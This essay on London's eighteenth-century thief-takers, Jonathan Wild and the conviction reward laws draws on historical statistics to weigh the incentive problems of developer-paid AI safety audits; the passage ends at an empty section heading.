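# England's thief-takers as a precedent for private AI auditing

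## Catching criminals in England before the police

A thief-taker was a private person who caught thieves, or recovered stolen goods, for money. Thief-takers worked mostly in London in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, when England had no modern police force and left most of the catching and prosecuting of criminals to their victims. Some thief-takers protected thieves, and some had innocent men hanged to collect a reward. Salaried public officers replaced them over about a century. Today, companies that build advanced AI models have begun to hire outside firms to check the models' safety, and six technology companies agreed to do so under a 2026 accord with the White House. What does England's experience with privately paid enforcers imply for safety checks that the checked company pays for?

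A developer is a company that builds and releases advanced AI models. An evaluator is an outside body, paid or unpaid, that tests those models or reviews the developer's claims about their safety. An AI audit is an outside check of a developer's models, practices and safety claims against a stated standard. Enforcement covers everything from finding a breach of a rule to penalizing it. An auditor who finds a breach reports it, and someone with legal power decides whether to fine the developer or stop a release. Eighteenth-century England divided the work similarly, with thief-takers producing suspects and evidence, juries convicting and judges passing sentence. A thief-taker's largest payments depended on a guilty verdict, which tempted him to accuse innocent people. By contrast, the company under examination usually pays the auditor whatever the finding, which tempts the auditor to overlook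 problems.

### A robbery in London around 1700

If two men robbed a shopkeeper on a London street at night, his nearest help was the night watch. Householders had to take turns patrolling set streets from nine or ten in the evening until sunrise, unpaid and on top of their ordinary work, armed only with a staff. Many preferred to hire a deputy. According to London Lives' *Policing*, part of an online archive about eighteenth-century Londoners, deputies already made up almost the whole watch in the richer districts by the late seventeenth century. If the watchmen caught a suspect, they usually held him in the parish watchhouse until morning.

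A constable supervised the watch. He was either another householder doing a turn of compulsory service or a paid substitute. By 1730 four in ten constables in the City of London, the old central district, were substitutes, and many stayed in the post for years. A constable could arrest offenders and carry out a magistrate's warrants, but most waited for a victim to complain or a warrant to arrive instead of looking for criminals themselves. They also lived among the people they would have had to arrest, some of whom might hit or sue them for it.

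In the morning a justice of the peace, the local magistrate, examined the suspect and either discharged him or sent him to prison. The justice could also bind the shopkeeper over, formally obliging him to appear in court and prosecute. The victim, not a public prosecutor, brought the case, which made it a private prosecution. He found the witnesses, paid the fees, and told his story first to a grand jury, which decided whether there was a case to try, and then to a trial jury at the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court. He was not supposed to have a choice, because the law required anyone who witnessed a felony, or serious crime, to try to arrest the felon and to report what had happened.

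The trial jury could acquit the prisoner, convict him on the whole charge, or return a partial verdict, which convicted him of a lesser offence. A full conviction for highway robbery carried a compulsory death sentence, although pardons saved about half of the people whom London's courts condemned between 1730 and 1790. Jurors who thought a man guilty but did not want him to hang could return a partial verdict, for example by finding that he had stolen without violence, or that the goods were worth less than the sum at which theft became a capital crime. Between 1720 and 1790 juries at the Old Bailey convicted 22,608 people of theft offences, and the historians Clayton and Shoemaker (2022), in *Blood Money and the Bloody Code*, calculate that 38 per cent of those verdicts were for a lesser offence.

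Many convicts who escaped hanging faced transportation instead, which meant that a court, or the Crown as a condition of a pardon, banished them overseas for a term of years. For most of the century they went to the American colonies. Returning early was itself a crime.

### Why victims did not prosecute

Most crimes never reached a courtroom. Clayton and Shoemaker note that only a small proportion of the crimes mentioned in diaries and letters led to a prosecution. Cost was one reason, since virtually every step involved a fee. According to London Lives' *Prosecutors and Litigants*, most of the people who brought cases at the Old Bailey seem to have been craftsmen, shopkeepers and employers. Parliament did not let judges order repayment of a prosecutor's costs until the 1750s, and at first only if he won. It dropped that condition in 1778.

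Prosecuting also took time. The victim first had to find the robber, in a city that had grown, by the estimate in London Lives, from about 400,000 people to nearly 600,000 in fifty years, many of them young migrants whom nobody knew. If he succeeded, the robber's friends might take revenge, or neighbours might press him to settle the matter quietly. He might also be unwilling to cause a hanging, particularly if the thief was young or had a good name in the district. In 260 capital cases at the Old Bailey between 1730 and 1800, the prosecutor won a conviction and then asked the judge for mercy.

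A victim who mainly wanted his watch back could agree not to prosecute in exchange for the watch or a sum of money. This was called compounding, and it was easier than prosecuting. Newspapers carried notices that offered a reward, no questions asked, for the return of stolen property, which they described as "lost". In 1718 Parliament made it a crime to take a reward for returning stolen goods without prosecuting the thief.

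Victims compounded because prosecuting a robber cost them money and took up working days, while the benefit of taking him off the streets went mostly to strangers. Compounding returned what they had lost but left the robber free to rob others.

### The reward laws

Parliament blamed the number of robberies on a lack of "due and sufficient encouragement" for catching robbers, and responded by offering rewards in a 1692 statute, *An Act for encourageing the apprehending of Highway Men* (British History Online). From 25 March 1693, anyone who caught a highway robber and prosecuted him to conviction could claim £40. The judge signed a certificate confirming the conviction and naming who had made the capture. Once the claimant presented it, the sheriff, the Crown's officer in the county, had one month to pay. A sheriff who failed to pay owed double, plus three times the claimant's legal costs.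 The judge settled any dispute between claimants over their shares. The captors could also keep the robber's horse, weapons and money, unless he had stolen them. If a robber killed someone who was pursuing him, the dead person's heirs received £40.

Anybody could claim the reward, victim or not, but only after a full conviction. An arrest or a partial verdict earned nothing, so a witness who expected a share had a financial reason to want the prisoner convicted on the capital charge.

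Over the following fifty years Parliament extended the scheme to other crimes, and the Crown added a larger reward of its own for London. Clayton and Shoemaker give these dates and sums:

| Year | Offence | Reward for each conviction |
|---|---|---|
| 1692 | Highway robbery | £40 |
| 1695 | Counterfeiting coins, or clipping silver from their edges | £40 |
| 1706 | Burglary, and housebreaking (its daytime equivalent) | £40 |
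| 1720 | Street robbery in or near London, by royal proclamation | £100 on top of the £40 |
| 1741 | Theft of sheep or cattle | £10 |
| 1743 | Returning early from transportation | £40 |

Parliament also offered a reward other than money. Under an Act of 1699, those responsible for convicting a burglar, housebreaker or horse thief received a "Tyburn ticket", named after the place where London hanged its criminals. The certificate excused its holder from serving as a parish officer, including as constable, which suggests that people disliked being constables.

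The £100 reward began with a proclamation by George I, which The London Gazette, the government's official newspaper, printed in January 1720. It applied to robberies in the streets and highways of London and Westminster and within five miles of them. The Crown set a time limit on the offer but kept renewing it, so the reward was in force for most of the period up to June 1752. The exact dates are a little uncertain, as Clayton and Shoemaker count three lapses, while London Lives gives a single gap from 1745 to 1750.

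Together the two rewards paid £140 for the conviction of a London street robber, enough to cover an artisan family's expenses for three and a half years at about £40 a year. But judges divided each reward among the people who had helped. In the 118 London awards that Clayton and Shoemaker studied, between two and seventeen people shared the money, with a median of seven. The median share was £8 of a £100 reward and £3 15s. (£3.75) of a £40 one. Someone who received both median shares got nearly £12 from a single case, more than a quarter of the artisan family's yearly expenses. Victims received more, with median shares of £14 and £6.

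Nobody watched the division of rewards very closely. The Treasury told judges to settle the shares in public at the end of each court session, but a judge who was short of time often signed a list from the clerk, who had often copied it from an agreement among the prosecutors themselves.

### King's evidence

The Crown could also spare a robber's life in return for evidence against his companions, since the people who had committed a robbery knew most about it. An accomplice who testified to escape prosecution was said to turn king's evidence. The 1692 Act gave this bargain a firm legal basis. A robber still at liberty who informed on two others had a right, once a jury convicted them, to a pardon for every robbery he had committed up to that point. Parliament made the same offer to coiners and clippers three years later. *An Act to prevent counterfeiting and clipping the coine of this Kingdom*,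 in British History Online's text, also let an apprentice who informed on them set up in trade at once, as though he had served his full term. The proclamation of 1720 promised a pardon to an accomplice who helped to convict even one street robber, and he could claim the £100 as well.

A London case of 1730 shows how much a conviction could pay. A jury convicted Richard Smith of robbing Thomas Dickenson of a hat, a wig, a pair of scissors and a sheath. The attack had left Dickenson seriously wounded, and he played only a small part in the prosecution. It went ahead because an accomplice in the robbery, John Wills, turned king's evidence and named Smith to a constable, John Cauthery. Ten men shared the £140 reward. Cauthery, who had recovered the stolen goods and had also arrested two other men whom the jury acquitted, received the largest share, £50. Wills received the second largest, £30,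 which was about nine months of an artisan family's expenses.

Wills may well have told the truth. But he risked being tried himself unless he gave the court someone else, and his £30 depended on whether the jury believed him. He would have been paid the same for naming the wrong man if the jury had believed him.

### Thief-takers and their two incomes

Before 1692, thief-takers lived on fees from victims. The reward laws gave them a second, much larger source of income. London Lives counts thirty to forty of them working in London in the 1690s and the early eighteenth century. Some were also constables. Others had started as informers, which was an older way of making money from the law. Since the sixteenth century, Parliament had let private people who prosecuted breaches of certain economic regulations keep half of the fine. In the 1690s, societies that campaigned against prostitution,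 drunkenness and Sunday trading began to use informers too. Two of the busiest were James Jenkins, a jeweller or clockmaker, and Bodenham Rewse, an embroiderer, who often worked with a City constable named James Cooper. According to London Lives, all three were thief-taking by 1693, when the £40 reward first became payable.

The two incomes called for opposite treatment of the thief. Victims paid to get their property back with no questions asked, so a thief-taker who wanted that fee had to leave the thief alone, at least for the time being. The state paid for convictions, so to earn the reward he had to hand the thief over. The same man could do both, and he chose which thieves to leave alone and which to hand over. As Clayton and Shoemaker point out, this gave him power over thieves, because he could threaten any of them with arrest and would make money if he carried out the threat. The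 authorities knew that many thief-takers were corrupt but put up with them because hardly anyone else brought in serious criminals.

Thief-takers officially received no income from suspects, but a thief who feared arrest had reason to give them cash, or a steady supply of stolen goods to sell back to the owners, in exchange for being left alone. A thief-taker who accepted was living off the people he was supposed to catch. This made him more like an auditor paid by the company under audit than he was when pursuing a £40 reward. Jonathan Wild built the largest business of this kind. He ran an office for the return of stolen property, prosecuted thieves for the rewards, and was hanged in 1725.

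## Jonathan Wild: selling stolen goods back to their owners

Jonathan Wild was a buckle-maker from Wolverhampton who came to London, ran up debts and spent several years in the Wood Street Compter, a City jail. The other prisoners taught him much about theft. One of them, Mary Milliner, was a prostitute and pickpocket who knew most of the thieves in London. After their release, the two lived as a couple and opened a public house near Cripplegate. By 1714 Wild was working for himself as a thief-taker.

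Much of what is known about Wild's methods comes from popular biographies, some of which went on sale within months of his hanging. H. D., a former clerk to a justice, published one in 1725 and admitted that most of it came from stories Wild had told about himself, and Wild liked to boast. The evidence from his trial is more reliable, and it shows him running his business in much the same way.

### Charles Hitchen

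Wild learned part of the trade from Charles Hitchen, the under-marshal of the City of London, one of two officers who were supposed to police its streets. Hitchen bought the post in 1712 for £700, although it paid only £60 a year. According to London Lives, he threatened to prosecute brothel keepers unless they paid him, and pickpockets unless they brought him what they stole. He made his money by not prosecuting people, and he does not appear as a prosecutor in the records of the Old Bailey or of Bridewell, the City's prison for petty offenders.

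The City's aldermen suspended Hitchen in 1713 after months of complaints, but let him keep a constable's powers. He took on Wild as an assistant at about this time. Wild later described their evenings together in a pamphlet, and Ex-Classics' *Jonathan Wild*, reprinted from the Newgate Calendar, a popular collection of criminal lives, gives long extracts. In one of Wild's stories, a biscuit-baker had lost a pocket-book containing a government bill worth £100. Hitchen had already bought it from the pickpockets for four or five guineas (a guinea was £1 1s.). He called on the baker to say that a reward of £10 was too low, and by the time the baker offered £40, Hitchen had disposed of the bill elsewhere.

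In another story Hitchen prosecuted two boys of about twelve for burglary at Kingston, in Surrey. Their parents told the court that he had encouraged the boys to steal. The judge, who thought Hitchen cared more about the reward than justice, summed up in the boys' favour, and the jury acquitted them.

Wild wrote this while trying to ruin Hitchen, his former partner and now his competitor. The aldermen had given Hitchen his post back in 1714, the two men had fallen out, and in 1718 they attacked each other in print. Hitchen's pamphlet, *The Regulator*, called Wild worse than a thief. Each man accused the other, probably correctly, of managing thieves for profit.

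### How the business worked

Statutes of 1702 and 1706 made it easier to prosecute receivers, the dealers who bought stolen goods. Those who stayed in business paid thieves less to make up for the risk, which gave Wild his opportunity. In Ex-Classics' account, he told a meeting of thieves that a pawnbroker would give them barely a quarter of what an article was worth, while the owner might pay half. He proposed that they sell the goods back to the people they had robbed, with him handling the sale.

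At first Wild or Milliner called on the victim with a story about an honest broker who had held on to some goods he suspected were stolen. The victim could have them back if nobody got into trouble and the broker was paid something for his efforts. Wild took his profit from the broker's payment, so he never had to ask the victim to pay him.

Once Wild was well known, victims of theft came to him. History Today's *Execution of the Thief-Taker General* cites a British Journal report from February 1725 that people who found something missing went straight to his office in the Old Bailey, the street beside the court. A visitor paid a crown (five shillings) for advice. Wild wrote down in a large book what the visitor had lost, where and when, and what reward he would give. A few days later Wild would report that the thieves were holding out for more. After another visit or two he named a price,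 and a porter delivered the goods in exchange for the cash. Wild told owners who asked that they owed him nothing, but he would accept a present.

Wild often knew all about the theft before the victim arrived, and he asked his questions partly for show. The Complete Newgate Calendar's *Jonathan Wild* explains that the list of stolen goods he got from the owner also let him check whether the thieves had kept anything back.

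*The Life of the famous Jonathan Wild*, which Hayward printed in *Lives of the Most Remarkable Criminals*, was written by someone who saw Wild in custody and claimed to know some of his customers' stories at first hand. One customer, a silk dealer near Covent Garden, had lost a parcel of damask intended for a duke's birthday suit. The duke's servant had already called for it, and the dealer offered Wild thirty guineas for its immediate return. Wild protested that he could do nothing so quickly, left the room for five minutes, then came back and told the dealer to go home. On the way, a man tapped the dealer on the shoulder and gave him the parcel, still sealed, in exchange for twenty guineas. The dealer went back and urged Wild to take the ten guineas he had saved, and Wild kept five.

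Thieves now did best by stealing things worth more to their owner than to anyone else, such as pocket-books and account books. They had mostly ignored account books until Wild created a way to sell them. The Grub Street Project's *Jonathan Wild* adds that he encouraged his thieves to rob people they could identify, so he would know whom to approach. Wild therefore created new reasons to steal, as well as recovering goods that thieves would have taken anyway.

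### Controlling the thieves

A thief who did business with Wild gave him the evidence for a prosecution. Wild knew what the thief had taken, from whom and when, and could usually find him. *The Life of the famous Jonathan Wild* describes how Wild treated thieves who sold their goods elsewhere or complained about his prices. He first lectured them on the wickedness of robbing honest people and warned them to expect no more help. Then he had an associate inform against them, or waited for their next theft and arrested them himself. Other thieves noticed the convictions, and Wild shared in the rewards for them.

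Wild could also get a thief off. The Complete Newgate Calendar tells of Arnold Powel, a prisoner who refused to pay Wild to save his life and then won an acquittal for lack of evidence. Wild learned of another burglary by Powel and persuaded the householder, a Mr Eastlick, to prosecute. This time Powel agreed to Wild's terms. Wild told Eastlick that the court would spend its first two days on other trials, then arranged for Powel's case to come on while Eastlick was away. With no prosecutor present, the court dismissed the charge and ordered Eastlick to forfeit the money he had pledged to guarantee his attendance. The judges reprimanded Wild when they learned what he had done. Powel was still in custody on another charge, and he was hanged in March 1717.

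Wild could do this because the victim had to bring the case. Anyone who could talk the victim into attending court, or keep them away, could decide whether a prosecution went ahead. When a prosecution was already certain, Wild sometimes offered his man to the authorities as king's evidence and supplied notes to make the testimony more convincing.

Convicts who had returned early from transportation were especially useful to Wild. A prosecutor could convict one of them by proving only the earlier sentence and the early return. They also could not testify against Wild, as London Lives points out, because the law did not accept convicted felons as witnesses. One accusation against him in 1725 was that most of his thieves were returned convicts and that he had chosen them for this reason.

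Wild earned money from both stolen goods and rewards for prosecuting thieves, and each business helped the other. He learned from the trade in stolen goods who had committed which robbery, which a man who lived on rewards alone would have had to investigate. The prosecutions frightened the remaining thieves into bringing him their goods at his price. The prosecutions also made him look like a servant of the law, which reassured his customers and made magistrates more willing to believe him.

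The trade in stolen goods probably earned Wild more than the rewards did. London Lives bases this view on reports that he kept whole warehouses of goods, and a rough calculation supports it. Before his trial Wild listed 57 people he had helped to convict of highway robbery or housebreaking, and each conviction carried the £40 reward. If he took only the median shares that Clayton and Shoemaker found, the rewards brought him less than £500, even if every robber on the list also carried the extra £100. Over the nine years in which he gave evidence, that is about £55 a year, not much more than an artisan family spent. He may well have taken a larger share than most claimants, but he also kept a big house, a staff and, for about two years, a ship that carried unclaimed goods to Flanders.

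### The clause of 1718

Parliament aimed a clause of the Transportation Act of 1718 at this trade. The Act's main promoter was Sir William Thomson, who as Recorder of London was a senior judge at the Old Bailey. The clause dealt with people who had "secret acquaintance with felons" and took money for helping owners recover stolen goods. Anyone who took such money, "directly or indirectly", became guilty of the same felony as the thief, unless he caught the thief and gave evidence against him. He therefore faced the same penalty as the thief, including hanging if the theft was a capital crime. The law became known as the Jonathan Wild Act.

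According to *The Life of the famous Jonathan Wild*, the judge behind the clause personally warned Wild to stop. Wild thanked him, carried on more openly than ever, and caught more thieves to make up for it. According to *The Complete Newgate Calendar*, the clause slowed his business for a while, but he revived it with more elaborate precautions. Sometimes he sent the owner's porter to wait at a street corner, where a stranger exchanged the goods for the money. Sometimes a stranger overtook the owner on the way home and gave him the goods with a note of the price. In riskier cases, Wild had the owner advertise a reward, no questions asked, for anyone who brought the goods to Wild's office. He could then pose as a trusted friend the owner had asked for help.

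No one convicted Wild under the clause for about seven years. Parliament had created a new crime without giving anyone the job of prosecuting it. Customers who got their goods back had no complaint, and would have had to tell a court about their own part in the bargain. The thieves knew the most, but to testify they would have had to confess to a theft, and returned transportees could not testify at all. The rest of the Act also gave Wild more returned transportees to control, because judges now sent far more convicts overseas and many came back.

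The offence was still law more than a century after Wild's death, when Parliament re-enacted it in the *Larceny Act, 1861* (Irish Statute Book) with a maximum penalty of seven years' penal servitude.

### The trial of 1725

Wild's business began to collapse when his own people quarrelled. Roger Johnson, a thief who captained Wild's ship, docked the mate's pay for some missing cloth, and the mate reported the smuggling to the authorities. Johnson was also feuding with Thomas Edwards, who kept a house where thieves met. Edwards told the authorities about one of Wild's warehouses, and a search uncovered a large quantity of stolen goods. When Edwards later had Johnson arrested, Wild started a brawl that let Johnson escape. Wild hid for three weeks and then went home, where the high constable of Holborn arrested him on 15 February 1725.

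Soon after Wild went to Newgate prison, he faced eleven accusations. He was accused of heading a "corporation of thieves" and of sending thieves to the gallows only if they hid their loot or refused to share it with him. The last accusation was that he had "often sold human blood" by finding false witnesses against innocent people, sometimes for the reward. No jury ever decided whether this was true, so it is much better documented that Wild protected guilty people than that he had innocent people convicted.

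According to London Lives, the government took charge of the prosecution on the orders of Charles Townshend, the Secretary of State. The Crown pardoned two convicts on condition that they gave evidence against Wild, who had often arranged much the same bargain for his own thieves.

In the end both charges concerned a box of lace, worth about £50, stolen from the Holborn shop of a widow named Catherine Statham. According to the evidence reprinted by Ex-Classics, Henry Kelly and Margaret Murphy swore at the trial on 15 May that Wild had sent them into the shop on 22 January and waited outside while they stole the box. They said he paid them five guineas for it and told them he could not expect more than ten from the owner.

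The first charge was that Wild had stolen the lace in Statham's house. His lawyers replied that he had been in the street, and that he might have been an accessory to the theft but the indictment did not accuse him of that. The judge, Lord Raymond, told the jury that Wild was plainly guilty in fact. But Raymond could find no similar case in the law books and told them he doubted whether the charge fitted. The jury acquitted Wild.

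Wild committed the second offence in prison, while awaiting trial. Statham had gone to his house on the evening of the theft, but he was not at home. She advertised a reward of fifteen guineas for the lace, with no questions asked. When she finally saw Wild, he promised to make enquiries. On 10 March he sent word that she should come to Newgate with ten guineas. There he had her give the money to a porter, who went out and returned with a sealed box containing all the lace except one piece. When she asked what she owed Wild, he said he wanted only her prayers.

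Wild had not touched the ten guineas, but the clause covered money taken indirectly. His lawyers, nearly reversing their earlier argument, now pointed out that Kelly and Murphy had sworn he took part in the theft. They argued that Parliament had written the clause for people who dealt with thieves, not for the thieves themselves. Lord Raymond had no doubts this time, and the jury convicted Wild.

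Wild had prepared a different defence, and before the trial he gave the jurors a printed list of people he had caught and helped to convict: 35 highway robbers, 22 housebreakers and 10 people who had returned from transportation. He added that there were others whose names he had forgotten, and that criminals still free were trying to have him killed. At sentencing he asked for mercy on the same grounds, saying the government had thought well of these services at the time. Thomson, who passed sentence, reminded him of the earlier warnings and called his trade that of a "broker for felony". Wild was hanged at Tyburn on 24 May, in front of a crowd that had thrown stones at him all the way there.

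### Why officials put up with him for a decade

Wild was right that the government had valued his work. By one count, he and his assistant Quilt Arnold caught 150 people. His biographer Gerald Howson credits him with bringing 101 criminals to justice, and Wild himself listed 67. London Lives counts forty Old Bailey cases in which he gave evidence between 1716 and 1724, most of them from 1719 to 1723, when he was breaking up several London gangs. Juries convicted 82 per cent of the defendants he testified against, compared with 63 per cent of all defendants. They acquitted all six defendants he spoke for.

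These figures do not show that he lied in court. He had dealt with many of the robbers, so he could pick out guilty people and bring strong cases against them. But a man who chose his cases to punish disobedient thieves could have had an equally good record. Magistrates saw the robbers he convicted and owners saw the goods he returned, but only Wild knew how many thieves he was leaving alone, and the thieves who knew part of it had good reason to keep quiet. So officials could not tell from his convictions whether he was reducing theft or managing it.

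Wild made money from owners, the Crown and thieves. Because he also controlled the information, he could decide for each robbery which income to pursue, and so which robberies reached a court. An AI evaluator would be in a comparable position if it earned fees from several developers, could also collect a reward for reporting any of them, and held the only record of its test results. A second evaluator testing the same models, or a rule that every result must go to a regulator, would remove much of that power, but nobody in London could check Wild's work in this way.

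It is still not entirely clear why the government turned on Wild in 1725. London Lives suggests that he had built up a kind of police force outside the law, and that ministers would no longer tolerate it. The government kept the reward system, however, and paid out £1,300 in rewards in December 1730 alone. More than a dozen thief-takers were at work in London in the early 1730s, many of them constables.

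## What the rewards did to prosecutions and verdicts

Wild's career shows what one unusually able man could do with the reward laws, but not whether the laws changed ordinary cases. Clayton and Shoemaker tried to find out by matching government records of reward payments to court records.

The study covers 2,251 rewards of £40 or £100, and 588 people who received a share of one. The £40 rewards come from three five-year periods, 1727–31, 1748–52 and 1780–84, and are recorded in Treasury account books that cover nearly the whole country but rarely name everyone who was paid. Most of the names come from the £100 rewards in London, where some of the signed receipts and court orders survive. The trial evidence comes from the Old Bailey Proceedings, a printed series of trial reports, and the gaol books of the Western Circuit, the route that judges travelled through six counties from Hampshire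 to Cornwall. In all three periods people believed crime was rising, so the sample shows the system at its busiest.

The payments were almost automatic. In the fifteen sampled years, the authorities paid a £40 reward for 94.7 per cent of full convictions for highway robbery, burglary and housebreaking at the Old Bailey. On the Western Circuit the figure was 97.7 per cent. Lost paperwork may explain some of the missing payments. Nobody had to petition for the money. A witness could therefore count on it if the jury convicted on the full charge.

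This regularity makes the effect of the rewards harder to measure, because there are hardly any unrewarded convictions to compare with the rewarded ones. Clayton and Shoemaker had to compare years, offences and regions instead, and these differed in ways other than the rewards.

### Prosecutions with and without the £100 reward

The £100 reward for London street robbers lapsed and returned several times, which created something like an experiment. Clayton and Shoemaker counted the people tried for highway robbery at each session of the Old Bailey, which met eight times a year.

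| Period | £100 reward in force? | Defendants per session |
|---|---|---|
| January 1715 to January 1720 | No | 2.5 |
| March 1720 to July 1727 | Yes | 4.0 |
| August 1727 to February 1728 | No | 2.4 |
| May 1728 to May 1745 | Yes | 5.0 |
| July 1745 to January 1749 | No | 2.2 |
| February 1749 to May 1750 | Yes | 10.9 |
| July to December 1750 | No | 11.3 |
| January 1751 to June 1752 | Yes | 5.6 |
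| July 1752 to December 1756 | No | 3.3 |

On average, five people stood trial for highway robbery at each session when the reward was in force and three when it was not, an increase of more than two-thirds. Clayton and Shoemaker conclude that the reward led victims to prosecute when they otherwise would not have.

The Crown offered the reward when it thought robbery was increasing, so more robbers might have come to trial in those years even without it. Nobody knows how many robberies took place. Clayton and Shoemaker acknowledge this problem, but I think it is more serious than they allow.

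The number of defendants peaked in the second half of 1750, when the £100 reward had lapsed, and halved after the Crown renewed it. A long war had ended in 1748, and by October 1749 about 40,000 discharged soldiers and sailors had come home to falling wages. By then, half of the crime reports in the newspapers concerned violent theft. According to London Lives, the number of offences of all kinds tried at the Old Bailey rose by 84 per cent between 1745 and 1749. Violent theft made up only 13 per cent of prosecutions even in 1750, so most of that rise came from offences the reward did not cover.

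By 1744, the Crown's £100 reward had been in force for sixteen years, by Clayton and Shoemaker's dates. Yet London Lives finds that the first five sessions of that year averaged only 2.2 indictments for highway robbery, about as few as in the years without a reward. That autumn, newspapers began covering the violence of the Black Boy Alley gang, a group of street robbers, and the next three sessions averaged 18. Parishes offered extra rewards and thief-takers pursued the gang, so money played some part. But the Crown's standing reward had done little by itself before the public became alarmed.

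The short lapse of 1727–28 fits the reward explanation better, since the rate of trials fell at once and doubled when the reward returned. But the numbers are tiny. Twelve people stood trial in the five sessions during the lapse, compared with the twenty expected at the earlier rate.

Parliament ended the automatic £40 payments in 1818. Highway robbery, burglary and housebreaking fell from 10.5 per cent of Old Bailey trials in the ten years before the change to 6.8 per cent in the ten years after. The number of these trials rose slightly, but the total grew by more than half, at a time when prosecutions for every sort of crime were climbing after the Napoleonic Wars. Losing the reward may have held back prosecutions for the three offences, or other kinds of theft may have grown faster.

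Comparing offences has a similar weakness. Between 1720 and 1790 the Old Bailey tried 3,157 people for highway robbery and 2,772 for burglary, but only 1,631 for pickpocketing and 1,512 for shoplifting, neither of which carried the £40 reward. Victims may have cared more about being robbed at pistol point than about losing a handkerchief. Housebreaking also carried the reward, yet only 521 people were tried for it. Some prosecutors may also have exaggerated the violence of an ordinary theft to turn it into highway robbery, in which case the reward changed the charge without bringing more thieves to court.

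The rewards probably brought more robbers to trial, given how often the rate moved in the expected direction. But the two-thirds figure also includes the effects of war, peace and panic, and probably overstates the effect of the rewards.

### Harsher verdicts

The reward depended on a full conviction, so its effect should also appear in the kind of verdict juries returned. The table gives Clayton and Shoemaker's figures for 1720 to 1790, and the last column is calculated from them.

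| Offence | £40 reward? | Full conviction | Partial verdict | All convictions | Full convictions as a share of all convictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway robbery | Yes | 42.9% | 12.1% | 55.0% | 78% |
| Burglary | Yes | 28.8% | 32.4% | 61.2% | 47% |
| Housebreaking | Yes | 22.6% | 44.5% | 67.1% | 34% |
| Pickpocketing | No | 9.8% | 40.6% | 50.4% | 19% |
| Shoplifting | No | 10.4% | 63.9% | 74.3% | 14% |

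Juries did not convict people accused of the rewarded offences unusually often, but when they convicted a highway robber, it was usually on the full capital charge. Shoplifters were more likely than highway robbers to be found guilty of something, but most of those convicted were found guilty only of a lesser charge. The gap in full convictions was widest when the rewards were largest. From 1720 to 1751, juries fully convicted 52.8 per cent of accused highway robbers, compared with 32.6 per cent of defendants across all offences.

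Clayton and Shoemaker explain this by what prosecutors and witnesses did. A victim who did not want to hang anyone could describe a milder crime to the grand jury, give weak evidence or stay away from the trial. A share of £140 in reward money discouraged such leniency. In one robbery trial of the 1780s, the judge complained that an officer had "strained the evidence" by falsely swearing that the prisoner had tried to escape. John Townshend, an officer with more than thirty years' experience of the Old Bailey, told a parliamentary committee in 1816 that officers often had the power to "turn the scale, when the beam is level", and that they stood to profit from doing so.

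Another explanation is the nature of the crimes. A jury could spare a shoplifter from hanging by undervaluing the goods, but it could less easily find that a highway robber had used no violence or threats when the victim had just testified to being threatened with a pistol. Jurors may also have thought that robbers deserved to hang.

The Western Circuit helps to separate these explanations, because the £40 reward applied there but the £100 one did not. Between 1748 and 1752 its juries fully convicted 52.3 per cent of accused highway robbers, almost three times the rate for pickpockets and shoplifters. So juries were severe on robbers even without the extra £100. The £40 reward also applied to burglars and housebreakers, but only a quarter of those whom western juries convicted were convicted in full, about the same as for the unrewarded offences. In London the proportion was 44.8 per cent.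 The £40 reward evidently did not produce full convictions everywhere it was offered. It may have worked only where witnesses knew how to earn it, or where jurors were willing to see burglars hang.

The change over time in London gives Clayton and Shoemaker more support. If juries fully convicted 52.8 per cent of accused robbers up to 1751 and 42.9 per cent over the whole period to 1790, the rate must have fallen to roughly 37 per cent after 1751, once the £100 reward had gone. But defence lawyers were also becoming more common, and they made a point of asking witnesses about reward money.

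Rewards may even have led to some acquittals. One objection to the £100 offer when it ended in 1752 was that jurors who knew about the money were less inclined to convict. If so, the overall conviction rate could look ordinary because two effects offset each other, with witnesses pressing harder and jurors believing them less.

The all-or-nothing payment matters most for modern schemes. If a scheme paid for proof that an AI developer had committed a serious breach but paid nothing for a minor one, claimants would have the same reason as the thief-takers to press for the more serious finding.

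### Who was paid for convicting Richard Smith

The full division of the £140 for convicting Richard Smith in 1730 shows what kinds of help the money bought.

| Recipient | Part in the case | From the £100 | From the £40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Cauthery | Constable; recovered the goods and arrested two other suspects | £35 | £15 | £50 |
| John Wills | Accomplice who named Smith | £23 | £7 | £30 |
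| Nicholas Tutton | Testified that Wills and the prisoners kept company and lodged together | £12 | £4 | £16 |
| Thomas Dickenson | Victim; identified his goods | £8 | £4 | £12 |
| Peter Levett | Took a pistol and powder from Smith's pocket | £6 | £2 | £8 |
| John Forster | Testified that he heard Smith confess to the justice | £4 | £1 | £5 |
| Henry Rogers | Confirmed Levett's evidence | £3 | £2 | £5 |
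| Three other men | Not recorded as testifying | £9 | £5 | £14 |

Dickenson, the victim, received the fourth-largest share of the reward. He had joined the case only after reading in the news that suspects were in custody. Tutton received more than Dickenson for evidence that mattered because it supported Wills, whose word alone was suspect. Each of these witnesses had a stake in the verdict, including those who corroborated others. The jury did show some skepticism, since it acquitted the two men Cauthery had arrested.

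Judges seem to have divided rewards roughly according to effort, so a victim who did more could earn more. In 1729 two robbers tied John Stout's hands and threw him into a ditch. He freed himself, chased them shouting "stop thief", stayed with one of them until a magistrate had examined him, and then prosecuted both. Stout received £60 of the £200 in proclamation rewards, while the constable, who had only taken the prisoners to jail, received £10. In 1754 the Attorney General confirmed that those who discovered, caught or prosecuted a robber all deserved a share.

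### Most people collected only once

A median of seven people shared each reward, so the money reached far beyond the thief-takers. Clayton and Shoemaker found the names of 485 recipients in London between 1728 and 1733, and 91.5 per cent of them appear in only one court session. Of the 41 who appear in more than one, 30 appear in two and none in more than seven.

They could identify the roles of 255 of these people. Four-fifths were victims or ordinary witnesses, such as passers-by who had answered a cry for help. Another 30 were parish officers and 21 were accomplices. In two-thirds of the rewards, the victim did not receive the largest share, which suggests how much victims relied on other people to catch the thief.

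These figures probably understate the number of regulars. Lists of recipients survive for only 28 of the 48 sessions in those years, and some of these cover only part of London. If a man collected money at two sessions, the chance that both lists survive is only about one in three. But two men with the same name could look like one regular. The figures also don't show how much each person received, and someone who collected at seven sessions could earn much more than a passer-by who collected at one.

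All but one of the 41 repeat recipients had a share in a £100 reward, partly because most of the surviving lists concern those rewards. But some thief-takers did prefer the larger sum. In 1735 a witness told the Old Bailey that he had asked Brogden Poplet, a "thief-catching bailiff", to help arrest a housebreaker. Poplet allegedly replied that it was not worth his while, as "there was but forty Pound for taking him".

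Clayton and Shoemaker argue from this evidence that historians have paid too much attention to corrupt thief-takers and too little to the thousands of ordinary people whom the rewards drew into prosecutions. Others think corruption was common among the regulars. The payment records cannot show which view is right, because a judge signed the same certificate whether the evidence at trial was true or false.

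### Rewards and hangings

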